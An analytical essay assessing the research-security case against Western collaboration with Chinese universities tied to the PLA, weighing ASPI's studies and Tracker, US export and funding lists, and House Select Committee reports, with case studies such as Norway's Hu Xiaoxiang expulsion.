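# The research-security case against collaboration with Chinese universities linked to the military

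## Which Chinese universities are tied to the military, and what critics say is wrong with working with them

Research security means protecting research from theft, misuse and covert foreign influence. Much of the current debate concerns China, particularly universities that work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Critics of collaboration, including think-tank analysts, US officials and members of Congress, argue that a foreign university helps a rival military when it trains these institutions' scientists or publishes with them.

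The label "PLA-linked university" covers some universities that the PLA runs and many more civilian ones that have documented defence research, partial supervision by a defence agency, or clearance for secret work. Much of the argument depends on which kind is meant and what the foreign partner does there.

### Three groups of universities

The plainest military tie is that some universities belong to the PLA. The largest of these for science and technology is the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, whose military status is undisputed. It built Tianhe-1A, once the world's fastest supercomputer. In *Picking flowers, making honey*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, Joske (2018) found that NUDT requires students applying to go abroad to show that they intend to return and serve the military.

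The Seven Sons of National Defence are officially civilian universities: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defence industry. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019), the report that launched an ASPI database of such institutions, estimated that about half of the seven universities' research spending went to defence. In 2018, Harbin Institute of Technology spent ¥1.973 billion (about A$400 million) on defence research. This was 52% of its research spending and nearly as much as the entire science budget of Australia's defence department at the time. More than 10,000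 graduates of the Seven Sons entered the defence research sector each year, just under 30% of those who found jobs. Among PhD graduates, the share was as high as half.

Joske concluded that it would be more accurate to call them defence universities. In *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Murphy places them between military academies and typical civilian universities, and thinks American universities should be cautious without refusing all collaboration. The figures are consistent with both views, since about half the research money and some 70% of the employed graduates went elsewhere.

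SASTIND, the state agency that oversees the defence industry, also supports ordinary civilian universities. It signs "joint construction" agreements with the ministries and provincial governments that run them, then helps the universities set up defence laboratories, funds designated fields of defence research and helps them join military projects. As of 2019 Joske had found 101 agreements since 1999, some of them signed by SASTIND's predecessor, covering 61 universities, including Tsinghua and Peking. At least 38 of the agreements dated from 2016 alone. The number of universities has stayed about the same since then. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) put it at 58 or more in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, a study for a US non-profit that advises on research risks.

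The amount of defence work varies widely among these universities. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, has been the subject of three agreements and hosts at least seven defence laboratories. Roughly 30% of its research spending went to defence in 2015, and 16.4% of its employed graduates joined the defence sector in 2017. Joske chose it as a case study because it resembles the Seven Sons more than a typical university, so its involvement in defence is probably among the highest in the group. At other universities, an agreement may fund only a few fields. One university expected about ¥7 million (A$1.4 million) to develop each field.

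The widest count of universities tied to the military includes all those with security credentials, which allow an institution to take part in classified weapons projects at one of three levels, roughly confidential, secret and top secret. More than 150 universities held them in November 2017, though Joske could identify only eight at the top level. Credentials are the weakest evidence about any single university, because they permit classified work without showing how much the university does.

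### Military-civil fusion, and how far it has got

The policy behind these ties is military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*), which links civilian science and industry with the military so that each strengthens the other. It grew out of an earlier policy, "civil-military integration", which Deng Xiaoping launched in 1978, largely to get military-linked state companies producing civilian goods. Hu Jintao promoted fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy under a central commission that he oversees personally. In a 2018 policy document on its programme for building world-class universities, the Chinese government called on universities to integrate into the fusion system. Officials now use the term less often in public, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, see no change in the goals for the defence sector.

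Military-civil fusion is "primarily aspirational", according to Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. American politicians have often talked about it as if it were finished. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles. Mike Pompeo, as secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese law obliges companies and researchers to share technology with the military, but Kania and Laskai found no such law. The supposed constitutional mandate is a line in the Communist Party's own constitution, which lists fusion among several strategies for party members to carry out. Kania and Laskai took the leadership's constant exhortation as a sign that reform was going too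 slowly, and they worried that Americans who thought fusion had already been achieved would come to suspect every Chinese researcher. Fritz (2021), in *The foundation for innovation under military-civil fusion*, likewise described the strategy as still in its early stages.

This is a good objection to the idea that everything in China is military. It weakens the critics' case about universities less, because most of Kania and Laskai's evidence concerns companies. They concede that several hundred universities take military funding, teach military students, do defence research or have set up units for that purpose. Joske did not claim that fusion was complete either. He wrote that barriers between the military and the rest of society still existed, and that the military had drawn in some universities further than others. He also doubted that SASTIND would meet its target for 2020, which by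 one university's account was to have five to eight defence fields and one or two defence laboratories at every university it supervises.

Newer evidence partly supports the critics. McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The Seven Sons won 114 of these contracts, Shanghai Jiao Tong University 15 and Tsinghua seven, including one for software that generates virtual adversarial targets for drones. Fifty-one universities won at least two. ASPI had rated 29 of those as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and eight were not in its tracker. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated "low", won five. So military work extends well beyond the universities that outsiders watch, and it includes applied development as well as basic science.

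The sums were small, though. Contracts to research institutions averaged about $161,000 where the notice gave a value. The dataset also includes only what the PLA chose to publish, and McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether fusion policy caused the pattern. By contrast, Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, credits the policy with speeding up the PLA's modernization. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a US congressional commission that military-civil fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States.

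I think the available evidence shows that several hundred Chinese universities do some work for the military and a few dozen do a lot. Critics need further arguments to show that foreign collaboration contributes to that work.

### What the critics say is wrong

They have four, which often run together in public debate and rest on evidence of very uneven quality.

Critics mainly object that collaboration transfers skill and knowledge to a rival military. People on the Chinese side sometimes say openly that they hope for this. Joske reported in 2018 that before one NUDT scientist left for a doctorate in quantum physics in Sweden, his supervisor asked him, "Without breakthroughs in physics, how can there be rapid developments in weaponry?" Research abroad can also closely match weapons work in China. A researcher from the institute that runs computer simulations of China's nuclear warheads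 published on polymer-bonded explosives, the type that detonates a warhead's core, while a visiting scholar at the California Institute of Technology. The US Office of Naval Research helped pay for the work.

Universities have replied that such research is lawful and civilian, as Curtin University in Australia did about its work with PLA experts on explosions and projectiles. The research is also often public, so the PLA could read the results anyway. Joske answers that this overlooks the training and expertise a partner takes home, which no journal article contains. That seems right, but intentions and matching subjects do not show how much the PLA gained, or how much longer it would have taken to make the same progress alone. Stoff and colleagues traced 1,793 papers that US researchers wrote with 45 Chinese defence laboratories between January 2019 and July 2025, but say they did not assess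 the technical advances.

Critics also worry about intelligence-gathering, because a partner can gain access to people, unpublished data and company secrets beyond what the project itself teaches. In a 2018 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that an official at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics invited a GE Aviation engineer to lecture there, then introduced him to an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. They said the officer used an alias and later asked for proprietary details of jet-engine fan blades. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has tied six Chinese universities to state hacking teams, in roles ranging from recruitment to carrying out operations.

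Joske counted at least 15 civilian universities with a record of this general kind, and argued that universities with strong military links were overrepresented among them. His count combines espionage with export-control violations and with universities that the US government named as aliases for the nuclear weapons programme. Because he chose institutions for the database based on their military links or known espionage, the database alone cannot show how they compare with Chinese universities in general.

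Critics also say that partners conceal who they are. Joske's 2018 study found PLA scientists abroad who claimed affiliation with institutes that exist only on paper. Concealment at civilian universities is milder. Of the 45 defence laboratories that Stoff and colleagues examined, only two use "defence" or "national defence" in any English version of their names. Most of the others call themselves a "national" or "state key" laboratory, a practice Stoff and colleagues call deliberate. These names can also make their own classification hard to check. The laboratory with the most American co-authored papers, 285 of them, is the State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University. They admit that no current authoritative source describes it as a "national defence" laboratory, and they rely instead on its mission of supporting the PLA. Still, they say that basic internet searches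 would have exposed many of the others. This sort of concealment misleads a partner who reads only English and does not look very hard. It matters mostly because it makes it harder to trust a university's assurance that it knew whom it was dealing with.

The last complaint, which has the least support of the four, is that a respected foreign partner lends standing to a military institution. Chinese state media do advertise such ties. The *People's Daily* wrote of NUDT's agreements with Oxford and Cambridge and of an "overseas study base" at Harvard. The general who oversaw the growth of NUDT's foreign links as its president later rose to the Party's Central Committee and to the head of the PLA's main research academy. Joske thought this was probably in part a reward for those links, but that is a guess about motives. The harm he lists is damage to the foreign university's own reputation,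 not prestige gained by the PLA.

### Training, joint research, partnerships and dialogue

"Collaboration" is a loose word as well, and the claims do not fit every form of it equally.

These objections apply best to the training of visiting scientists. A doctoral student spends years learning laboratory methods, with access to colleagues and equipment. The host country usually benefits when foreign graduates stay to work, but it seems to get little of that benefit here. In 2013 the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, claimed that all the students NUDT had sent abroad in recent years had come back on time. Students can also conceal their military training when they apply, as NUDT has advised them that they may leave military and political courses off their academic records.

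Joint research is more mixed. Co-authors may share a laboratory for a year or exchange a few emails, and a publication database records either collaboration as one paper, which is why Stoff and colleagues call their data a crude measure. The subject matters as well. Joske allowed that a small part of the work with the PLA is open and fundamental enough for the benefits to outweigh the risks. A possible example he gave is the Daya Bay neutrino experiment, a multinational physics project that involves NUDT.

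Institutional partnerships, such as joint laboratories, shared colleges and training agreements, involve money and prestige. The University of Technology Sydney agreed to set up a joint centre with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military radar. The centre was initially meant to bring in up to A$20 million over five years. The university reportedly dropped three of the joint projects after Australia's defence department raised concerns. Such a partnership can pass skills to the Chinese partner for years and lets it advertise its link to a foreign university. But the partnership is visible, and the university can include a right to withdraw in the contract.

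Dialogue, meaning talks among experts or officials, is the furthest removed from laboratory work. Joske explicitly distinguished open exchanges between militaries from the research ties he criticised, and called them largely beneficial because they build understanding and communication. He was referring to officers visiting each other's institutions, so his approval does not automatically extend to every meeting of academics. But the claim about skills applies much less when nobody is learning a technique. The worries about intelligence and standing remain. The approach to the GE engineer, for example, began with an invitation to give a lecture.

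## What ASPI's studies found and how they were done

ASPI has tried twice to measure these ties. In 2018 Joske estimated how many PLA scientists had gone abroad and looked at how some of them described themselves. A year later he and several colleagues launched a database that rates Chinese institutions by how close they are to the military. The 2018 study covers people who belong to the PLA. The database depends much more on judgement, because more than half of its original entries were civilian universities.

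### Counting papers and people

Joske started by searching Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed literature, for 16 PLA institutions and aliases, leaving out medical scientists. The number of papers that scientists at these institutions wrote with colleagues outside China rose from 95 in 2006 to 734 in 2017. In 2017 the leading partner countries were the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany, in that order. Over the whole period, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had the most joint papers of any foreign university, with the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney close behind.

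A search like this misses people who visit without publishing. So Joske also read Chinese military newspapers, university websites and recruitment guides, and traced individual careers through conference programmes and LinkedIn profiles. He estimated that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007.

Joske based his estimate on a 2013 *People's Daily* report that NUDT had sent 1,600 people abroad as students or visiting scholars "in recent years". He assumed that this meant 2007 to 2013, or about 230 a year, and applied that rate to later years to reach a cautious figure of well over 2,000 for NUDT alone. NUDT scientists wrote about 80% of the PLA's joint papers with foreigners. If they were also 80% of the people sent abroad, the total for the PLA is 2,000 divided by 0.8, or 2,500. Joske says a second set of data supported the estimate, but he withheld it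 to keep the sources from being taken offline.

The start date is a guess, and the share of papers only roughly indicates the share of people. In August 2013 the *PLA Daily* gave a much lower figure of just over 600 people in recent years, although that may cover only those on longer courses. But Joske found that NUDT sent around 100 doctoral students abroad in 2016, and he thinks doctoral students are about half of all those who go. That makes roughly 200 a year, close to the rate he assumed. The estimate is probably the right order of magnitude, but "more than 2,500" sounds too certain. Joske calls 2,500 the median estimate in a note.

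Joske estimated the number for each country by multiplying the total by that country's share of the joint papers. British scientists co-wrote about 21% of the papers, which gives 525 PLA scientists in Britain. Britain and the United States each received about 500, Australia and Canada about 300 each, and Germany and Singapore a little over 100 each. These figures are less reliable than the total because a paper with authors in two foreign countries counts twice, as Joske admits, and co-authors may not have travelled at all.

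Joint work with the PLA was also a very small part of scientific collaboration with China. Laurenceson and Zhou (2020), in *The Australia-China science boom*, counted 56,487 papers in 2019 that had both American and China-based authors. The PLA's 734 joint papers with the whole world in 2017 come to little more than 1% of that number. A university could conclude that the problem is minor, and a critic could reply that science would lose very little by giving up the PLA papers. Joske's view is closer to the critic's. He called most collaboration with China productive and welcome, but worried that universities' failure to treat the PLA differently would discredit all of it.

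The bigger difficulty is that a joint paper is evidence of contact but doesn't show the military gain that critics infer from it. A few of Joske's examples come closer to showing gain. Researchers at CSIRO, the Australian government's science agency, worked on cloud computing with NUDT scientists who were using it for combat simulations. In 2016 NUDT specialists in graduate education advised students to choose a foreign institution primarily for its relevance to their work in China. Joske concluded from such advice that PLA scientists typically use the skills they gain in Australia on military projects. That goes too far, because the advice shows what NUDT wanted but not how often it happened. Measuring the gain would require comparing the later work of scientists who went abroad with that of similar colleagues who stayed at home, which Joske did not attempt.

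The universities replied in October 2017, when Joske and the Australian academic Clive Hamilton first raised the matter in the press. A deputy vice-chancellor of UNSW wrote that fears for its intellectual property or security were "entirely unfounded". One UNSW professor had worked with PLA scientists on Australian Research Council grants worth A$2.3 million. Curtin University said its work was lawful and civilian. That may well be true, but legality is limited reassurance because, as Joske pointed out, Australia's export-control law at the time did not stop anyone from teaching controlled technology to a PLA member in Australia.

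### Institutes that exist only on paper

Most PLA scientists abroad appeared to be open about where they came from. Joske found two dozen new cases of scientists who were not, at least 17 of whom travelled to Australia. This is about 1% of the 2,500 people sent abroad. The real share is probably higher, because about half of the 2,500 went on short visits, and few of these visitors left any trace online. The large Australian share may partly reflect that ASPI, an Australian think tank, looked hardest there.

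Joske found some of the false affiliations by comparing the authors' details in Chinese journal papers with those in the English abstracts that the journals often print. In one paper, the Chinese text placed the first author at the PLA Information Engineering University, which trains signals intelligence officers. The English text placed the same person at the "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute", which seems to exist only in name. Authors using the institute's name had published more than 1,300 papers, with or without foreign co-authors. Joske sampled these authors and showed that nearly all of them worked at the PLA university. One, a signals engineer, gave the institute as his affiliation when he visited McMaster University in Canada in 2011 to work on wireless communications.

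Other cover names once belonged to real institutions. The PLA's Institute of Surveying and Mapping in Zhengzhou became part of the same military university in 1999, yet scientists kept using a version of its name that left out "PLA" on nearly 300 papers. Nine scientists used it at a mapping conference that UNSW hosted in December 2015. The programme listed 40 Chinese military scientists, and most of the other 31 openly gave NUDT or a research institute of Norinco, China's largest arms manufacturer, as their employer.

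Researchers from the Information Engineering University used both its real name and a cover name at the same conferences, which would be odd in an organised deception. Joske could not tell whether each person was free to choose. There is some evidence of instructions from above. Yang Jian, a New Zealand member of parliament who had once taught at a PLA language institute, named a civilian university as his former employer when he applied for residency. He later told reporters that "the system asked me to use the partner university". Joske has strong evidence that misleading names were common and that people travelled under them, but much less about who decided to use them or why.

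### Hu Xiaoxiang in Norway

His work on cover names is also relevant to a Norwegian court case. In January 2015 Norway expelled Hu Xiaoxiang, a Chinese doctoral student at the University of Agder, and his supervisor, Hamid Reza Karimi, a citizen of both Germany and Iran. The authorities had concluded that Hu's work could help develop hypersonic cruise missiles. Hu was officially working on wind power, but he and Karimi had also written five papers on air-breathing hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. A Norwegian grant for offshore wind research had supported some of that work.

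Both men went to court, and in September 2015 both won. *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers* (Scott, Peel and colleagues, 2020), a study from King's College London, describes the court's reasoning. The Oslo District Court doubted that Hu had belonged to a military research collaboration when Norway expelled him. It also found that he had no knowledge of aerial vehicles that would interest Chinese scientists, and could not have acquired any in Norway. The court accepted that Karimi had written papers with Chinese researchers, but not that he had exported knowledge from Norway for the Chinese military. The university praised the decision as a win for academic freedom. The Chinese embassy, in Xinhua's *China glad to see court ruling against scholar's expulsion from Norway* (2015), called the allegation against Hu "totally baseless".

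Three years later Joske published evidence that makes part of this ruling look doubtful. Hu's papers with Karimi gave his affiliation as the "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology", another cover name, this one for the university that does research for the PLA's missile force. According to the website of that university's missile research centre, Hu won an award in 2014 for a doctoral thesis on hypersonic aircraft. His supervisor there was a PLA general. That year Hu also received 250,000 renminbi (about A$50,000) from the Chinese government for three more years of hypersonic research, and by 2016 he was a lecturer at the centre. Joske found no mention of the general, the missile university or the cover institute in the judge's ruling on Karimi's case. The ruling on Hu is not public, and neither is much of the evidence.

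The Norwegian state appealed the ruling in Karimi's favour and won in June 2016. According to ABC News' *Expelled researcher anchor verdict* (2016), a machine-translated news item, the appeal court gave weight to the Norwegian defence research institute's view that his work would probably contribute to a new Chinese long-range missile. His lawyer objected that publishing in open journals could now count as exporting technology. A law student in Bergen had made a similar point shortly before the appeal in *Utvisning i sikkerhetssaker* (2016), calling expulsions over knowledge transfer peculiar because the activity is normally lawful and Karimi's research was the basis of his right to live in Norway. Karimi had already resigned. In newsinenglish.no's *Iranian professor quits amidst controversy*, his lawyer said Karimi feared "intense control and surveillance" even if he won. It is unknown whether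 the state also appealed in Hu's case.

Joske's evidence makes it hard to doubt that Hu had a military employer, but what he took home from Norway is much less clear. Scott and colleagues report that the security police first became suspicious because of papers the two men had written before Hu moved there, so he must have brought some expertise with him. They also point out that the same control methods work on many kinds of system, and that using them on wind turbines does not automatically lead to missile research.

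### The China Defence Universities Tracker

The 2018 study was of little use to a university checking a civilian partner, so ASPI launched the China Defence Universities Tracker in November 2019. Joske and his colleagues worked mostly from the websites of Chinese universities and government agencies. They recorded each institution's supervising agency, number of defence laboratories and designated defence research fields, security credentials, ties to arms companies, and any known espionage or illegal exports. They then rated each institution as very high, high, medium or low risk.

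The first version put 92 institutions in the top risk category: 52 belonging to the PLA, 20 civilian universities, 12 arms conglomerates and eight security or intelligence bodies. It rated another 23 institutions high risk and 44 medium or low risk, all of them civilian universities. About half of the 87 civilian universities in the database were therefore rated medium or low risk. The Canberra Times' *ANU linked to very high risk Chinese universities* incorrectly described all 92 institutions in the top category as universities.

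The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, is an example of how ASPI arrives at a rating. It has seven defence laboratories and ten designated defence research fields, including anti-jamming technology and radar-absorbing materials. The radar manufacturer China Electronics Technology Group has been one of its supervising agencies since 2006. In 2012 the US government added the university to the Entity List as an alias of the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. Foreign bodies on the list need a licence to receive specified American exports. The university and the academy run a radiation laboratory together. Joske also reports that the dean of the university's computer science school runs a company that sells video surveillance systems to the authorities in Xinjiang.

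One would expect this record to earn a rating at or near the top, but Joske's case study gives the evidence without the rating. *The 2025 expansion* (2025) describes ASPI's matrix of risk factors but doesn't give their weights, and ASPI invites readers with questions to get in touch. An outsider can therefore check the facts about a university and still be unable to work out its score. ASPI also adds other considerations case by case. For example, it rates Shanghai University as high risk partly because of its links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China Seas. Such links may matter to a foreign ministry but are of little use to a chemist planning a joint experiment.

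In September 2025 ASPI expanded the database to more than 180 institutions, adding about 20 and revising more than 60 existing profiles. It now covers the Chinese Academy of Sciences (which has no risk rating), three joint-venture universities (including Duke Kunshan) and research partnerships with Russia. ASPI has kept adding to it, and in September 2026 it added eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau. A recent listing of the database, which Joske began, has 186 entries. It lists Harbin Institute of Technology as very high risk and Peking University as high risk.

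ASPI also changed ratings, explaining in The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* that dozens of leading universities had deepened their research partnerships with state-owned arms manufacturers. The announcement did not name the universities whose ratings had changed, so it is hard to tell how much a new rating reflects a change at the university rather than new information or a new emphasis at ASPI.

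The Tracker has become harder to check in other ways too. Some Chinese universities and agencies deleted pages it had cited, and ASPI keeps the dead links because some are the last public evidence. ASPI has put most profiles behind a paywall, leaving three free. It says in *Help & Support* that it needs the income to sustain the project and that others often republish independent research.

### What the ratings can support

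ASPI picked institutions for their known ties, so the proportion it rated high risk cannot be generalized to all Chinese universities. ASPI also warns that institutions missing from the database may still present a risk. The contract data that McFaul and colleagues collected are the nearest thing to an outside test of the ratings, which did moderately well. Most of the universities that won several of the PLA's AI contracts had one of the two higher ratings, though many did not.

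The ratings also apply to whole institutions rather than individual projects. ASPI says the Tracker is not a blacklist, and that a small college seeking a partner for a summer language course, for example, would have less reason to worry than a large research university. In 2019, the Australian National University had links with at least five of the Seven Sons, and those that The Canberra Times described were mostly student transfers, summer schools and recruitment sessions. The university replied that it sought permits from the defence department for any project with possible military applications. That is a reasonable answer about formal projects, but it doesn't address what students learn in ordinary courses.

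The US State Department helped fund the Tracker's launch in 2019, while the department's leaders were campaigning against military-civil fusion. ASPI says it produces the Tracker independently, under its own editorial standards. The funding is little reason to doubt a fact taken from a Chinese university's own employment report, which anyone who reads Chinese could check while the page was online. It is a better reason for caution about the choice of institutions and the unpublished weights, where readers have to trust ASPI's judgement.

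Other investigators have found the same kind of contact without repeating Joske's counts. Dagbladet's *Generalen og kandidaten* (2022) found that several researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology had published with colleagues at NUDT. In the United States, Stoff and colleagues cite an earlier search in which Stoff found about 27,000 papers from January 2019 to January 2025 that American institutions had written with Chinese ones tied to the military or to defence research. This is many times Joske's total, but Stoff included institutions that support defence research, while Joske counted only the PLA's own. Both searches suggest that such collaboration continued after ASPI drew attention to it, but neither checks the figure of 2,500 scientists.

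## What US government lists and congressional investigations add

Unlike ASPI ratings, US government lists have legal force, but the three cited most often restrict different things. The Entity List restricts exports, the Section 1286 list restricts Pentagon-funded research, and the Section 1260H list restricts dealings with Chinese companies. Calling a university "blacklisted" is therefore of little use without naming the list.

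### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List. A committee of officials from several departments can add a foreign entity by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. The standard for adding an entity is much lower than proof in court. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the entity has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

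The Bureau of Industry and Security added NUDT to the Entity List in February 2015. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* says the bureau did so because NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which US officials believed were helping with work on nuclear explosives. Exporters then needed a licence to send NUDT anything the export regulations cover, although the bureau would judge each application on its merits.

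According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), NUDT continued to obtain goods under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not yet on the list. The alias did little to hide the university's identity, since *guofang keji* means "defence science and technology" in Chinese. The bureau added the alias and the addresses in June 2019, and licence applications now face a presumption of denial.

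In June 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security added two of the Seven Sons, Harbin Engineering University and Harbin Institute of Technology, to the Entity List. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020) states that both had acquired or tried to acquire American goods for PLA programmes, and that Harbin Institute of Technology had sought US technology for missiles. These notices add to ASPI's work because they describe what a university did as well as whom it answers to. However, they are very short, and an outsider has to take the facts on trust.

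The Entity List does little to stop joint research. Its licence requirement applies only to items "subject to" the export regulations. Those regulations exclude published information and also technology that arises from fundamental research, meaning research that scientists intend to publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. An American professor can therefore usually write an open paper with a colleague at NUDT without a licence, but would need one to send that colleague an ordinary laptop.

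### The Section 1286 list

Congress addressed research directly in Section 1286 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. It requires the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, to list foreign institutions that engage in "problematic activities". The latest version, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, came out in July 2026 and names 130 institutions: 88 in China, 33 in Russia and nine in Iran. About 40 of the Chinese institutions belong to the PLA, and the list also includes all of the Seven Sons.

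In July, the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's best-known civilian universities, to its blacklist. Frontado (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*, described the change as extending the list beyond military-linked institutions. That description does not fit Shanghai Jiao Tong, which SASTIND co-supervises and which has won AI contracts from the PLA.

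Some entries cover only part of a university. The list includes only one defence laboratory at Central South University and only the security think tank, CISS, at Tsinghua. It also gives "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute", the cover name that Joske exposed in 2018, as another name for the PLA's Information Engineering University.

The Department of War says it has confirmed that these institutions do things that make the theft or misuse of US-funded research more likely. It publishes the names without reasons, so a reader can't tell why Fudan is on the list. This makes the list harder to check than the Entity List or ASPI's database.

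A listing was mainly a warning until Congress turned it into a ban. Since fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, the Pentagon has not been allowed to fund fundamental research that involves a listed institution or uses its equipment. This closes much of the gap that the Entity List leaves, but it does not cover research that other agencies fund. The practical effect is probably wider, because the Pentagon also warns researchers that working with anyone at a listed institution may hurt their chances of federal funding.

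### The Section 1260H list

The Section 1260H list covers "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, such as the large genomics group BGI, though people sometimes mistake it for the list that covers universities. The legal definition requires commercial activity as well as a link to the PLA or to military-civil fusion. A listing bars a company from Pentagon contracts, and in January 2026 the Department of War announced that listed companies would also stop receiving its awards for fundamental research. The other two lists are better starting points for a university checking an academic partner.

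### What the Select Committee counted

Much of the pressure for tighter rules came from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), chaired by the Republican John Moolenaar. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), its joint report with the House education committee, counted more than 8,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 that had US government funding and co-authors in China. It also criticised joint institutes, which American universities set up in China with Chinese partners, under Chinese law and with Chinese majorities on their boards.

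The Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025, looked only at Pentagon funding. Investigators found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had a Chinese partner. They identified the partners mainly from Chinese-language sources, and found that more than 700 of the papers involved what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. Moolenaar put the latter figure at about 800 in a video, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s committee determines DOD fails to protect taxpayer-funded defense research*.

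The committee defines the defence base broadly, to include the PLA, the Seven Sons, arms companies and defence laboratories, but also every department of every university that SASTIND co-supervises. It also gives no total for comparison, so 1,400 papers could be a large or a small share of what the Pentagon funds. The committee thanks Stoff and his co-author Eads for data and software, so its count is not independent of the count of defence laboratories by Stoff and colleagues.

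Most of this collaboration was allowed at the time. The Pentagon's June 2023 policy prohibited only active participation in a "malign" foreign talent recruitment programme, and treated work with the PLA itself as something to discourage or manage. The papers are therefore better evidence that the rules were weak than that researchers broke them.

### An AI case, step by step

The committee's first case study concerns decision-making under uncertainty, a subject central to AI. *On Detection of the Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had authors at Beihang, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Arizona State and the University of Texas at Austin. The US Navy's and Army's research offices and NASA helped fund it.

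The investigators first looked at the Chinese partners. SASTIND co-supervises Shanghai Jiao Tong, and Beihang has been on the Entity List since 2001 for its work on rockets and drones. The investigators then found that the Navy grant was for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems" and the Army grant was for work on information integrity and manipulation in adversarial settings. Both grants ran into 2026. From the paper's subject, the committee concluded that its methods had direct uses in autonomous systems, electronic warfare, cyber defence and surveillance. It also said NASA's involvement might violate the Wolf Amendment, which bars the agency from bilateral cooperation with China without special permission.

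The facts about the partners and the grants are solid, but the conclusion about military use is weaker. A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model of choices made in stages. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The usual task is to find the rule for choosing actions that maximizes expected total reward. The same model can describe a drone searching for a target or a shopkeeper deciding how much stock to order.

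The committee lists uses of the general model without explaining what this paper added to it or what the Chinese authors learned. The title of the Navy's grant is better evidence because it shows that the sponsor hoped for a military use, though one grant can pay for many pieces of work and its title doesn't describe each of them. The case does show that the Navy was helping to pay for research with a university that another part of the US government had listed 24 years earlier. Today the Pentagon could not fund the same collaboration, since Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong are both on the Section 1286 list.

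### The $2.5 billion, and better evidence of a gain

Coverage of *Fox in the Henhouse* often mentions a figure of $2.5 billion. The Mining Journal (2025) reported that some 700 defence grants, together worth more than $2.5 billion, had funded the 1,400 papers. The committee's own text mentions "over 300" grants, so it is unclear how many grants the sum covers.

Either way, the sum is the value of the grants. A grant that produced twenty papers would count in full even if only one had a Chinese co-author. The sum does not measure money sent to China, the value of anything the PLA learned, or the cost of the joint papers, which would come to an implausible $1.8 million each.

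Two other cases come closer to showing a military gain. One rests on a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body, about an American professor's 12 years of work with Wuhan University of Technology. The document credits the partnership with "leading China to develop new materials and technologies for cutting-edge defense weapons". This seems to be a direct Chinese statement that the work helped with weapons, and Joske had little evidence of that kind, though institutions tend to exaggerate the value of their own partnerships.

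In the other case, a Duke University specialist in aeroelasticity (how structures bend and vibrate in an airflow) ran a joint laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons. A Chinese scientist who studied under him from 2009 to 2015 has led defence projects in the same field. Critics worry about this path from training to weapons work, though the case can't show how much the scientist would have achieved without Duke.

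The committee is less careful with a case about nitrogen research. It quotes a Chinese news article predicting that metallic nitrogen would make a fourth generation of nuclear weapons possible. In the next paragraph it writes that such articles credited the research with enabling breakthroughs in those weapons, as if the breakthroughs had already happened.

The committee's first recommendation is more cautious. It is for the Pentagon to assess whether the results of the affected grants went into military programmes and whether they also reached China's military, which implies that the committee did not already know.

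### The effect on policy

In a memo of 9 December 2025, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, ordered damage assessments of selected cases from reports by the Select Committee on the CCP, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026). The assessments were due to begin within 45 days and could provide much better evidence than a count of papers. Michael also ordered a central store for risk reviews. The committee had complained that one Pentagon office often repeated checks that another had already made on the same applicant.

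The committee counts the ban on research awards to Section 1260H companies as one of its recommendations that the Pentagon adopted. But it had asked for a much broader ban, covering any research done with a body on any US restricted list, not just awards to listed companies.

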